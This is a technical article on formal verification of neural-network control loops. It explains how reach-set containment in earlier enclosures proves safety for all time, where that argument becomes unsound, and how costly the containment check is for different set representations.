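# Proving unbounded-time safety of neural control loops by checking that a reach set falls inside an earlier one

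## Background: neural control loops and the sets that enclose their behaviour

In a neural control loop, a neural network controls a physical system. At regular intervals, the network reads the system's state and computes a control input, the system moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Engineers train such controllers for cars, aircraft and spacecraft, and must then show that the loop never enters a dangerous state. Simulation cannot prove this because it tests only finitely many of the infinitely many starting states. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the loop and checks at each step that the set contains no dangerous state. Most proofs of this kind cover only a fixed number of steps. Under certain conditions, the proof extends to all time if a later set fits inside earlier ones.

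### The loop and its reach sets

Write x(k) for the state at step k, a list of n numbers, N for the network and f for the plant, which is the system being controlled. The loop is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))).

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, combine plant and network into a single closed-loop map, written here as F, so that x(k+1) = F(x(k)). Real loops are also subject to disturbances. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, add noise to both the plant and the measurements that the network receives, and assume only known bounds on each. When the disturbance w(k) comes from a bounded set W, F(S) is the set of all states that the loop can reach in one step from a state in S under a disturbance in W.

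The safety problem also needs an initial set X_0 and an unsafe set U. The reach sets are defined by R_0 = X_0 and R_{k+1} = F(R_k), and the loop is safe if no R_k intersects U. This condition covers only the sampling instants, so a plant that moves continuously needs a separate argument for the times between them.

A finite-horizon proof covers the reach sets from R_0 to some R_K and leaves later ones open. For example, *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019) verifies an emergency-braking controller for a car that starts 97 to 97.5 metres from an obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 metres per second. The proof covers 60 steps of a fifteenth of a second each, or four seconds. That horizon was a reasoned choice, since full braking from that speed takes about 30 steps. But in a simulated run from almost the same start, the car took 128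 steps to stop, so the proof ends before the car stops.

Current practice appears to favour finite time horizons. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools tackled 12 benchmarks. Every specification ends at a fixed time, ranging from 0.4 to 40 seconds. Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend finite horizons in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* because failures often show up early, if at all, and a model with drifting parameters may not stay valid for long. These reasons are good for a car that brakes once, but weaker for a controller that has to hold a pendulum upright indefinitely.

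Unbounded-time safety is also harder to decide in principle. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that for many classes of system no algorithm can always decide whether the system reaches a given state, and that some of these problems become decidable when the time horizon is finite. We should therefore expect a method for unbounded time to return no answer on some loops.

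### What a ReLU network does to a set

Many of these controllers are ReLU networks. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer is affine, meaning linear plus a constant. Once the sign of every z is fixed, each hidden neuron outputs either z or zero, so the whole network is one affine map.

The sign of a ReLU neuron's input z may vary over a set of network inputs. Suppose a tool has established that z lies between l and u for every network input in the set. If u ≤ 0, the neuron always outputs zero, and if l ≥ 0, it always outputs z. In both cases the neuron is stable and the tool can treat it exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the tool must either split the set or approximate the neuron.

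Tran and colleagues' exact method cuts the set along z = 0 and processes the two halves separately. With q unstable neurons, this can produce up to 2^q pieces, and the pieces multiply again at the next control step. On the braking system, the exact method took 831 seconds for 50 steps, while a variant that wraps all the pieces in one box after every step took 104 seconds.

The alternative keeps the set whole and traps the neuron between two straight lines. Li and colleagues give the bounds for an unstable neuron as

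αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75, so at z = 0 the upper bound is 0.75 while the neuron's output is 0. Combining such bounds layer by layer gives affine upper and lower bounds on the network's output over the whole input set.

One small identity will do a lot of work in later examples:

z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

For z = 2 it gives 2 − 0, and for z = −2 it gives 0 − 2. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, use it to carry the state alongside the controller's layers, so that a linear plant and its controller become one ReLU network that ordinary network verifiers can process. It also means that a ReLU network can realise linear feedback exactly. For any matrix K, the network

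N(x) = K ReLU(x) − K ReLU(−x)

computes Kx with 2n hidden neurons and no error at all. Every linear feedback loop x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k) is therefore a neural control loop too, and any obstacle that arises for linear loops arises for neural ones.

### Enclosures and invariant sets

Tools rarely compute reach sets exactly. Even with a linear plant, a ReLU controller and a box of initial states, the reach sets are in general not convex, and a convex description of a non-convex set has to include extra states. Tools therefore compute an enclosure X_k, a set that contains R_k and possibly other states. If X_k does not intersect the unsafe set, neither does R_k. An intersection is inconclusive, because it may contain only states outside R_k.

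In the usual scheme, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe, the tool first encloses all control inputs that the network can produce on X_k, then all states that the plant can reach from X_k under those inputs. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that the scheme arose from joining existing methods for networks to existing methods for plants, and that early versions had large errors. One cause, according to Everett and colleagues, is that the scheme pairs every state with every control in the range, although the network assigns each state only one.

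A one-dimensional loop shows how much this can matter. Let the plant be x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), and let the network compute −x/2 by the identity above, so that the loop halves the state at each step. From X_0 = [−1, 1], the exact reach set after one step is [−0.5, 0.5]. The two-stage scheme finds controls in [−0.5, 0.5], adds every such control to every state in [−1, 1], and returns [−1.5, 1.5].

A tool that keeps the affine bounds on N as functions of x gives a tighter enclosure, and how much tighter depends on α. Both hidden neurons are unstable here, with l = −1 and u = 1. Taking α = 0 for both puts the next state between 0.75x − 0.25 and 0.75x + 0.25, which gives [−1, 1]. Taking α = 1 for both puts it between 0.25x − 0.25 and 0.25x + 0.25, which gives [−0.5, 0.5], the exact answer. For the same loop and initial set, the widest enclosure is three times as wide as the narrowest.

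The excess in an enclosure also carries over from one step to the next. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a careful one-step method that encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between polyhedral bounds, combines these bounds with the network in mixed-integer optimisation problems, and solves the problems to obtain a box around the next states. Repeating the step can still produce coarse sets. In the spacecraft-docking benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues report, the enclosure from the tool CORA grows extremely large over 40 seconds, although the simulated trajectories look stable.

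An enclosure X_k must at least contain R_k. Step-by-step enclosures meet a stronger requirement, F(X_k) ⊆ X_{k+1}. The next set then contains the successors of every state in X_k, including states the loop never visits. The two-stage scheme has this property automatically. Entesari and Fazlyab give it up to get tighter bounds with easier computation. They compose k+1 copies of the loop into one deep network and bound its output over X_0 directly. The result contains R_{k+1}, but a state in X_k that lies outside R_k may have a successor outside X_{k+1}. This is harmless over a finite horizon but matters a great deal for the containment argument.

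Any proof of safety for all time relies on an invariant set, a set S with F(S) ⊆ S. A trajectory that starts in S is still in S after one step, and therefore after every later step, at least at the sampling instants. If S also contains X_0 and does not intersect U, the loop is safe for all time. Althoff and colleagues list computing invariant sets among the uses of reachability analysis, and note that this approach often gives better results than Lyapunov functions, the energy-like functions that control theorists traditionally use for the purpose.

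### Ways to store a set

A computer has to hold X_k as a finite list of numbers, and the choice of list determines what the tool can do quickly.

A box is a set {x : a ≤ x ≤ b}, where the inequalities hold in each coordinate. In three dimensions, it is a rectangular block with edges parallel to the axes.

An H-polytope is a bounded set {x : Ax ≤ b}, with one inequality per row of A. A V-polytope describes the same kind of shape by its corners, as the convex hull of points v_1, …, v_r. In the plane, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Either description can be converted into the other, but one may be much larger than the other. A box in 12 dimensions, the number of state variables in the competition's quadrotor benchmark, has 24 inequalities and 4,096 corners.

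A zonotope is the set {c + α_1 g_1 + … + α_p g_p : −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1}, with centre c and generators g_i. Sliding a line segment along a second segment sweeps out a parallelogram, and sliding that parallelogram along a third segment in the same plane sweeps out a hexagon. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

A star set has a similar formula, {c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ d}, but any system of linear inequalities can constrain its coefficients. The general definition allows arbitrary conditions on α, but Tran and colleagues restrict it to linear ones. When the coefficients are bounded, their allowed values form an H-polytope, and the star set is the image of that polytope under an affine map.

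A template polyhedron is a set {x : Cx ≤ d} where the matrix C is fixed in advance, so the tool computes only the offsets d. The rows of C fix the directions of the faces, and the tightest fit uses the smallest offsets that still contain the enclosed set. A box is the special case in which every face is perpendicular to an axis.

Three set operations come up constantly. Network layers and linear plants apply affine maps. Adding an independent disturbance to the state requires a Minkowski sum, the set of all s + t with s in one set and t in the other. Splitting at an unstable neuron requires intersecting a set with a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Most of the following table condenses a comparison by Althoff and colleagues. The row for template polyhedra follows from the formula and assumes that both sets share the same directions.

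| Representation | Affine map | Minkowski sum | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | generally not a box | add the bounds | compare the bounds |
| H-polytope | cheap if the matrix is invertible | can be exponential in n | join the lists of inequalities |
| V-polytope | map each corner | can multiply the number of corners | expensive |
| Zonotope | map centre and generators | add centres, join the generator lists | generally not a zonotope |
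| Star set, linear constraints | map centre and vectors | add centres, join vectors and constraints | add constraints |
| Template polyhedron | recompute every offset | add offsets, which gives an enclosure | take the smaller offsets |

The table partly explains why Tran and colleagues chose star sets. Splitting at a neuron adds one constraint, and the next layer's affine map leaves the constraints unchanged. State and control also share the same coefficients α, so the tool keeps track of which control belongs to which state. Some current tools use non-convex sets. CORA, for instance, uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of coefficients and can therefore follow a curved boundary.

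### The support function

For a closed, bounded set S and a direction ℓ, the support function is

ρ_S(ℓ) = max {ℓᵀx : x in S}.

Imagine a flat wall, perpendicular to ℓ, that moves in from far away until it touches S. The support function records where it stops. For a zonotope there is a closed formula,

ρ(ℓ) = ℓᵀc + |ℓᵀg_1| + … + |ℓᵀg_p|.

With centre 0 and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), the zonotope extends to 2 in the first coordinate and to 1 in the second. Boxes have a closed formula too, and for a V-polytope it is enough to check every corner. H-polytopes and star sets require a linear program, which maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard solvers handle such programs efficiently.

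If the unsafe set is the half-space aᵀx ≥ β, then X_k avoids it exactly when ρ(a) < β, so a safety check takes one evaluation of ρ. Evaluating ρ in each template direction also gives the offsets of the tightest polyhedron with those directions that contains X_k.

### What coNP-complete means in practice

Checking whether one set lies inside another can be far harder than storing either of them. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) recall in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* that the problem is coNP-hard for two zonotopes. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A coNP-hard problem that also belongs to the class is called coNP-complete. For zonotope containment, a short proof of "no" is a single point of the first zonotope that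 lies outside the second, which a linear program can confirm. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every "yes".

No algorithm solves a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time on all inputs unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a linear program in standard form, Kulmburg and colleagues cite a running time that grows with the number of variables to the power 3.5 at fixed accuracy, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the running time by about 11. By contrast, trying every combination of a zonotope's extreme coefficients takes twice as long with each extra generator, and 40 generators give about a trillion combinations.

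This describes the worst case. Small instances may take a fraction of a second, and a fast test could still exist that returns "yes" only when containment holds and "unknown" whenever it cannot confirm this. How soon the check becomes slow depends on the dimension and on how the tool stores the two sets.

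## State the condition so that it proves safety forever

The cost of a containment check matters only if passing it proves something about the infinite future, and that depends on how the tool obtained its sets. Take step-by-step enclosures first, so that F(X_i) ⊆ X_{i+1} for every i, with X_0 the initial set. If none of X_0, …, X_{k−1} intersects the unsafe set U, any one of these conditions proves that the loop is safe at every step:

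- X_k ⊆ X_0
- X_k ⊆ X_j for some j < k
- X_k ⊆ X_0 ∪ X_1 ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}

Each condition implies the one below it. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) uses the union form. Its procedure computes one set after another and returns "safe" once the union condition holds. If a set touches U, the procedure stops without an answer. If neither happens, it may run forever.

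### Why the union is invariant

Let S = X_0 ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}. A state in S lies in some X_i with i ≤ k−1, so all its successors lie in X_{i+1}. If i+1 is less than k, then X_{i+1} is one of the sets that make up S. If i+1 = k, the successors lie in X_k, and the test has just shown that X_k is inside S. In one line,

F(S) = F(X_0) ∪ … ∪ F(X_{k−1}) ⊆ X_1 ∪ … ∪ X_k ⊆ S.

So S is invariant. It contains the initial set, and it avoids U because each of its members does.

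This argument covers all three conditions, but under the narrower ones we also know which set the state is in at each step. If X_k ⊆ X_0, the state is back in X_0 at step k, in X_1 at step k+1, and so on round the cycle. If X_k ⊆ X_j, the state passes once through X_0, …, X_{j−1} and then cycles through X_j, …, X_{k−1} forever. The sets before X_j must still be safe, since the state visits them. Under the union condition we don't know which set the state is in, because at step k two different states may lie in two different earlier sets.

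The union condition can hold where the other conditions never do. Take the loop x(k+1) = −x(k)/2 + w(k), where the disturbance w(k) can be anything between −1 and 1, and start from X_0 = [2, 4]. The exact sets are X_1 = [−3, 0], X_2 = [−1, 2.5] and X_3 = [−2.25, 1.5]. X_3 fits inside X_1 ∪ X_2 = [−3, 2.5], so the union condition holds at step 3, although X_3 fits inside neither X_1 nor X_2 alone. Later sets alternate between slightly too high and slightly too low, and none ever fits inside a single earlier set.

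If X_k is inside X_j, it follows that the tool will put X_{k+1} inside X_{j+1}, and so on, only if the tool is monotone, meaning that a smaller input set always gives an enclosure inside the one for the larger set. Tools that choose new bounds at each step need not be monotone. In the earlier example of the loop that halves its state, the tool may choose the slope α for each unstable neuron. With α = 1, it maps [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5]. With α = 0, it maps the smaller set [−0.8, 0.8] to [−0.8, 0.8], which is larger than the output for [−1, 1].

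The proof above avoids the problem because it applies the exact map F, which is monotone by definition, to sets the tool has already stored, without running the tool again. If the tool continued past step k, it might return a larger set, or even one that touches U, but the proof would still hold.

The proof also extends to tools that split the initial set and follow each piece separately. The union of all the stored pieces is invariant if the successors of every piece lie in that union. The pieces can therefore reach containment at different steps, and one piece's reach set may be contained in a set computed from another piece.

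### A loop that leaves its initial set and returns

Consider the system x(k+1) = 0.8 R x(k), where R rotates the plane by 45 degrees, and let X_0 be the square of half-width 1 centred at the origin. The system is a neural control loop if the plant's next state equals its control input and a ReLU network computes that input as 0.8Rx, which is possible by the identity for linear feedback.

The corner (1, 1) is √2 ≈ 1.414 from the origin. One step rotates it onto the vertical axis and shrinks that distance to 1.131. So X_1 is a diamond with corners at (±1.131, 0) and (0, ±1.131), which stick out of X_0. The initial square is therefore not invariant, and the test fails at step 1. Two steps together rotate the square by 90 degrees and scale it by 0.64, so X_2 is an upright square of half-width 0.64. This is well inside X_0, so the test passes at step 2.

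The invariant set here is X_0 ∪ X_1, a square with a small triangular tip in the middle of each side. It is not convex, and no one had to guess its shape in advance.

The example also shows why X_1 has to be safe. Suppose U contains every state whose second coordinate is at least 1.1. Both X_0 and X_2 are disjoint from U, and X_2 lies inside X_0. But the loop takes (1, 1) to (0, 1.131), which is in U, so a tool that checked only every second step would wrongly report that the loop is safe.

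The sets in this example are exact, and that matters, because boxes around the same sets would grow at every step.

### Sets bounded directly from the start

According to *ReachLipBnB* (2022), almost all approaches compute enclosures step by step, each from the previous one. The main alternative bounds step k directly from the initial set X_0. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) calls the step-by-step approach "concrete" and the direct one "symbolic". *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) credits both terms to a 2022 paper by Sidrane and colleagues. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls bounding the final step directly from X_0 "one-shot" reachability.

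Direct bounds are usually tighter, but a direct X_k may miss some successors of states in X_{k−1}. The invariance proof requires X_k to contain all of them.

The test can then pass an unsafe loop. Let the loop be x(k+1) = x(k) + 1, which arises when the network always outputs 1 and the plant adds that output to the state. From X_0 = {0}, the exact reach sets after one and two steps are {1} and {2}. Suppose a tool returns the loose but correct set X_1 = [0, 5], then computes the second step more precisely and returns the exact set X_2 = {2}. Since X_2 ⊆ X_1, the second and third conditions hold. If U = [10, ∞), all three sets are also safe. But the state grows without bound and enters U at step 10.

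Every enclosure in this run is correct, but the successors of X_1 = [0, 5] fill [1, 6], and X_2 contains only one of them. Entesari and Fazlyab's method does not guarantee at any step that the next enclosure contains every successor of the current one.

The problem is easier to overlook in runs that mix concrete and symbolic steps. Rober and How's algorithm computes concrete enclosures until one violates a safety constraint, then recomputes that enclosure symbolically from an earlier set. In their first example, the fifth enclosure, computed from the fourth, violates a constraint, so the algorithm replaces it with one computed directly from X_0. The fourth enclosure stays as loose as before, so the new fifth one might well lie inside it, just as {2} lies inside [0, 5].

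Mixing concrete and symbolic sets can save time and memory. On a ground-robot problem with 52 steps, Rober and How's algorithm succeeded in about 9 seconds. Splitting the initial set into 648 boxes also worked, but took 540 seconds and all 32 GB of memory, and a purely symbolic method ran out of memory. The tool in *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) works similarly. It uses concrete sets by default and tightens individual ones symbolically where the safety check fails. Both methods target a finite horizon, where the mixture is sound. It becomes unsound only when someone adds a containment test to the resulting list of sets.

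Trimming causes the same problem. If a tool intersects a step-by-step enclosure with a direct bound for the same step, the intersection still contains R_k. But it may no longer contain F(X_{k−1}), which would break the chain of inclusions at step k.

### Two ways to repair the test

One fix is to compare X_k only with the initial set. Suppose X_k encloses the states reachable at step k, is computed directly from X_0, and satisfies X_k ⊆ X_0. Then the exact reach set R_k satisfies R_k ⊆ X_k ⊆ X_0 = R_0. Each exact reach set is the one-step image of the previous one, so the earlier proof applies and R_0 ∪ … ∪ R_{k−1} is invariant. Because R_i ⊆ X_i, this union is also safe if each of X_0, …, X_{k−1} is safe. The union of the enclosures may not be invariant, but the proof does not require this.

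In the drifting example, this version of the test never passes, since X_k contains k and X_0 contains only 0. The test must compare X_k with the same initial set from which the tool computed its bounds. If the tool stored the box [0, 5] as its initial set but bounded later steps from {0}, then X_2 = {2} would fit inside the stored box and the test would again pass wrongly.

The comparison with X_0 is useless for loops that settle somewhere else, such as a drone that takes off and then hovers. For such loops, the tool can treat the whole of a later set X_j as a new initial set. It then computes sets Y_1, …, Y_m, where Y_i contains everything that the loop can reach from X_j in i steps. If Y_m ⊆ X_j, every trajectory from X_j is back in X_j after m steps. The loop is then safe forever if X_0, …, X_j and Y_1, …, Y_{m−1} all avoid U. The tool may compute the sets up to X_j in any sound way, because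 they only have to contain the true reach sets.

Restarting from X_1 = [0, 5] in the drifting example gives [1, 6], then [2, 7]. Neither set lies inside [0, 5], so the test correctly fails.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, use a version of this restart. They divide the state space into cells and store each enclosure as a set of cells. From an enclosure C_k, they compute the next m enclosures, each directly from C_k, and then restart from C_{k+m}. The algorithm stops when C_{k+m} = C_k, although C_{k+m} ⊆ C_k would be enough for the proof. They also keep every intermediate set, because otherwise the result would cover only every m-th step.

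One of their test cases is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, with a generative network standing in for the camera. For starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading, the enclosures settled into an invariant set of 383 cells with m = 1 and 240 cells with m = 2. The m = 2 set is tighter, but computing the transitions for all cells took about 3,955 machine-hours, compared with 51 for m = 1. The "(k, l) induction" in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, also restarts from an intermediate set.

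The easiest way to repair a mixed run is often to have the tool record which set it used to compute each enclosure, and over how many steps. Suppose the tool computed X_m directly from X_0 and every later set from the one before. Then X_m, X_{m+1}, … form an unbroken chain, so the tool may compare X_k with any of X_m, …, X_{k−1} or with their union, but it must not use X_1, …, X_{m−1}.

### Disturbances

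The proof is the same with disturbances, since F(S) already covers every disturbance in W. Bacci and colleagues allow one disturbance in the plant and another in the network's observations, each from a fixed set. The sets must be fixed because if a sensor's error grows as the sensor ages, successors computed with today's error bound do not cover next year's behaviour, even from the same state.

The proof also assumes that the disturbance can take any value in its set at each step, regardless of earlier values. Some uncertain quantities, such as the unknown mass of a vehicle's load, instead stay the same throughout a run. A tool can still treat the mass as a disturbance that may change at every step, which is sound but includes trajectories that cannot happen. Alternatively, it can add the mass to the state, with an update rule that leaves it unchanged. The containment check must then compare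 pairs of original state and mass, since a position that is safe with a light load may be unsafe with a heavy one.

A direct k-step bound has to hold for every sequence of k disturbances. Akinwande and colleagues make the disturbance at each step a separate input to their symbolic bounds, so the number of inputs grows with the horizon. Once a bound covers all sequences, both repairs work as before.

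### Plants that move between samples

Most physical plants move continuously, while the controller acts only at sampling instants. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) consider plants whose control input stays constant between samples. They prove, in a formal logic with computer-checkable proofs, that two conditions on a set S give safety for all time. Every trajectory that starts in S must be back in S one sampling period later, and it must stay in the safe region throughout the period. They also require that the controller use only inputs that the actuators can deliver.

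Let X_i enclose the states at the i-th sampling instant, and let T_i enclose every state the plant passes through during the following period if it starts in X_i. Containment must hold at the sampling instants, for instance X_k ⊆ X_0 ∪ … ∪ X_{k−1}, and the tubes T_0, …, T_{k−1} must avoid U. At any later time, the state at the most recent sampling instant was in one of the sets X_0, …, X_{k−1}, so the matching tube contains the state until the next sample.

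Without the tubes, the conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the plant circles the origin at distance 1, completing one turn per sampling period, and the network always outputs zero. If the plant starts at (1, 0), it is at (1, 0) at every sample, so the containment check succeeds at step 1. But half a period after each sample, the plant is at (−1, 0). If that point is unsafe, the loop becomes unsafe within the first period.

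The tubes may extend outside the invariant set as long as they avoid U. A tube cannot replace a sampled set in the containment check, because in the middle of a period the plant is still following an input the network computed earlier, so the state alone does not determine what happens next. If X_k lies inside T_0 but not inside X_0, some of its states may have appeared in the run only mid-period, under an old input. The tool has not computed what happens when the network samples those states.

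Some tools produce both kinds of set. For each control period, *POLAR-Express* (2023) computes flowpipes, which enclose the continuous motion, and uses them to enclose the state at the next sampling instant. Other tools replace the continuous plant with a discrete-time formula. For their comparison, Akinwande and colleagues used forward Euler integration, which moves the state in a straight line along its current direction for one time step. A closed run on such a model proves that the model is safe, but extending the proof to the plant requires a separate error bound.

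### Controllers with a clock or a memory

The proof uses the same map F at every step, so it fails when the controller depends on time. Suppose a controller alternates between two networks. The loop halves the state under the first network and triples it under the second. From X_0 = [−1, 1], the first step gives X_1 = [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside X_0. But the second step gives [−1.5, 1.5], and the state grows by half every two steps.

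Making the clock part of the state fixes this. If the controller repeats every p steps, the tool may compare X_k only with sets X_j where k − j is a multiple of p. In the alternating example, the tool compares X_2 with X_0, and the test correctly fails. The same rule works for unsafe sets that repeat, such as a gate that opens and closes on a schedule. If the controller follows a plan that never repeats, the clock never returns to an earlier value, so the tool cannot compare any of the sets. It must then enclose the changing part within fixed bounds and treat it as a disturbance.

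Memory causes a similar problem. Recurrent networks, integrators and state estimators all carry information from one step to the next. Consider a controller with a counter h that starts at 0 and increases by 1 at each step, and let the loop be

x(k+1) = x(k) + ReLU(h(k) − 100), with x(0) = 0.

For the first 101 steps x stays at 0, so a test that checks only x passes at step 1, even though x grows without limit after those 101 steps. The tool has to check containment for the pair (x, h), which never repeats.

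The check can still ignore a coordinate soundly if the enclosure lets that coordinate take every value. Bacci and colleagues do this with template polyhedra that are unbounded in some directions. Their tool then computes successors for all values of the ignored coordinate, instead of only for the values seen so far.

### Why some safe loops never pass

If the conditions are stated correctly, a passed test is a proof, but some safe loops will never pass any version of the test, even with unlimited time and arbitrarily tight sets. This follows from *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024), which proves that no algorithm can decide, for every neural control loop, set of initial states and set of target states, whether the loop ever reaches the target. When the target is the unsafe set, this is the safety problem.

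The undecidability theorem holds even for very simple loops. The plant returns its control input as the next state. The network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers of ReLU neurons and integer weights. There is a single initial state and no disturbance, and the target consists of all states in which one chosen coordinate has a given value. Undecidability also holds with a single hidden layer, but then the number of inputs and outputs grows with the problem that the network encodes.

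The proof turns a simple computer, called a two-counter machine, into a neural control loop. The machine has a numbered list of instructions and two counters that hold whole numbers. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from a counter unless it is already 0, jumps to another instruction if a counter is 0, or stops the machine. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever stops.

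The loop's state is (p, c_0, c_1), the current line number and the two counters. The network has to carry out one instruction per step, so it needs to recognise which line is current. A few ReLU neurons can do this. Set y = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) and

a = ReLU(y − 2 ReLU(y − 1)).

For whole numbers, a is 1 when p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. For example, y is 1 and a = 1 − 0 = 1 when p = ℓ, while y is 2 and a = 2 − 2 = 0 when p = ℓ + 1. Schilling and Zimmermann build one small subnetwork for each instruction and use signals like a to switch on the right one. The loop reaches the line "stop" exactly when the machine stops. An algorithm that decided safety for all such loops would therefore decide which machines stop, which no algorithm can do.

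The counters in this construction can grow without limit, but bounding the state would not by itself make the problem decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose neurons cut off their output at 1.

Although safety is undecidable for these loops, a program can detect every unsafe one by simulating it step by step until it reaches the target. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this result to sets of initial states and to a wider class of plants, including those that switch between several linear rules. If a sound containment method could eventually prove every safe loop safe, running it alongside the simulation would decide every case in finite time, which contradicts the theorem. Every sound containment method must therefore fail to prove some safe loops safe, whatever sets it stores and however it chooses them.

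A three-line machine shows how a safe loop can fail the test. Line 0 adds 1 to c_0, line 1 jumps back to line 0 if c_1 is 0, and line 2 stops. Since c_1 is always 0, the machine never reaches line 2, so the loop is safe. But c_0 keeps growing, so the exact reach sets are single points that never repeat, and the test never passes. If the tool lets c_0 take every value from 0 upward, the test passes at step 2. A person can see at once that c_0 is the coordinate to relax, but by the theorem, no automatic rule for choosing what to relax can succeed on every safe loop.

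## Choose a set representation with the cost of its check in mind

Even for a loop that can pass the test, the containment check may take microseconds or may take too long to be practical, depending mostly on how the tool stores the outer set. The outer set is the earlier enclosure, and the new enclosure, called the inner set, should fit inside it.

If the outer set is an H-polytope with inequalities a_iᵀx ≤ b_i, for i from 1 to q, then a closed, bounded set S lies inside it exactly when ρ_S(a_i) ≤ b_i for every i. The check therefore takes q evaluations of the support function ρ_S. If S is a zonotope, each evaluation is a single sum, so checking it against a box in 12 dimensions takes 24 comparisons, however many generators it has. The same check for a star set takes 24 linear programs. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, show how to merge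 the q programs into one. The merged program is useful as a constraint in a larger optimisation problem, but they note that solving the small programs separately is often faster.

The initial set is usually a box, so checking X_k ⊆ X_0 takes little computation for all these representations. The check becomes harder when the outer set is a later enclosure that the tool stores as a V-polytope, a zonotope or a star set.

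Each of these descriptions defines a set as all the points that can be computed from allowed coefficients. To show that one point is inside the outer set, the tool solves a linear program to find coefficients that produce it. But the inner set has infinitely many points, and different points may need different coefficients. If the inner set is a V-polytope, checking its corners is enough, because the outer set is convex. Otherwise the tool has neither the corners of the inner set nor the inequalities of the outer one, and both lists can be exponentially long.

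In the table below, "hard" means coNP-hard, and an ellipsoid is the image of a ball under an affine map. Boxes and template polyhedra count as H-polytopes when they are the outer set.

| Inner set | In an H-polytope | In a V-polytope | In a zonotope or star set | In an ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-polytope | compare each corner with each inequality | one linear program per corner | one linear program per corner | one formula per corner |
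| Box or zonotope | one sum per inequality | hard | hard | hard |
| H-polytope or star set | one linear program per inequality | hard | hard | hard |
| Ellipsoid | one formula per inequality | hard | hard | one semidefinite program |

A semidefinite program is a convex optimisation problem that solvers handle in polynomial time to any fixed accuracy, though more slowly than a linear program. Every check in the first row is easy, but storing corners in high dimensions is impractical for most tools, so in practice the outer set's representation determines how much computation the check takes.

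### An H-polytope inside a V-polytope

The oldest hardness results in the table come from *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* (Freund and Orlin, 1985), which considers the nine ways to choose an inner and an outer set from H-polytopes, V-polytopes and balls. Earlier work had solved six of these containment problems in polynomial time. Freund and Orlin proved the other three coNP-complete: an H-polytope in a V-polytope, an H-polytope in a ball, and a ball in a V-polytope.

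Their proof for an H-polytope in a V-polytope starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding, for a given matrix A, whether there is a vector x with n entries, each 1 or −1, such that every entry of Ax is at most 1. The inner set contains all x that satisfy these inequalities and have entries between −1 and 1. The outer set is the V-polytope with the 2n corners ±(n − ε)e_i, where e_i is the i-th unit vector. It contains exactly the points with |x_1| + … + |x_n| ≤ n − ε.

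Within the box from −1 to 1, this sum reaches n only at vectors of 1s and −1s. If one of these vectors satisfies the inequalities, it belongs to the inner set but lies outside the outer one. Freund and Orlin show that if none does, the inner set stays at least a certain distance from all of them, and they choose ε small enough that the inner set then fits inside the outer one. A fast containment check would therefore solve the NP-complete problem. The check is slow because the outer set has 2^n faces, even though it has only 2n corners.

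The problem stays coNP-complete when the inner set is a cube, as Villanueva and Houska (2026) recall in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*. They prove that, for a linear plant whose controller may choose any input u from a polytope, it is also coNP-complete to decide whether every state in an H-polytope X has an allowed input that keeps the next state in X. This too is a containment problem whose outer set is not given by inequalities. X must lie inside the set of states for which a suitable u exists, and that set is a projection of a higher-dimensional polytope.

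A fixed linear controller u = Kx removes the difficulty. The next state is (A + BK)x, so the inequalities of X translate directly into inequalities on x. A trained network also determines the input, but enclosing the successor states then raises the problem of unstable neurons again.

### Star sets that are H-polytopes in disguise

*Containment Problems for Projections of Polyhedra and Spectrahedra* (2015) proves that checking whether a star set lies inside an H-polytope takes polynomial time, while checking whether an H-polytope lies inside a star set is coNP-complete. The hardness follows from Freund and Orlin's result, because every V-polytope is a star set whose vectors are the polytope's corners and whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1.

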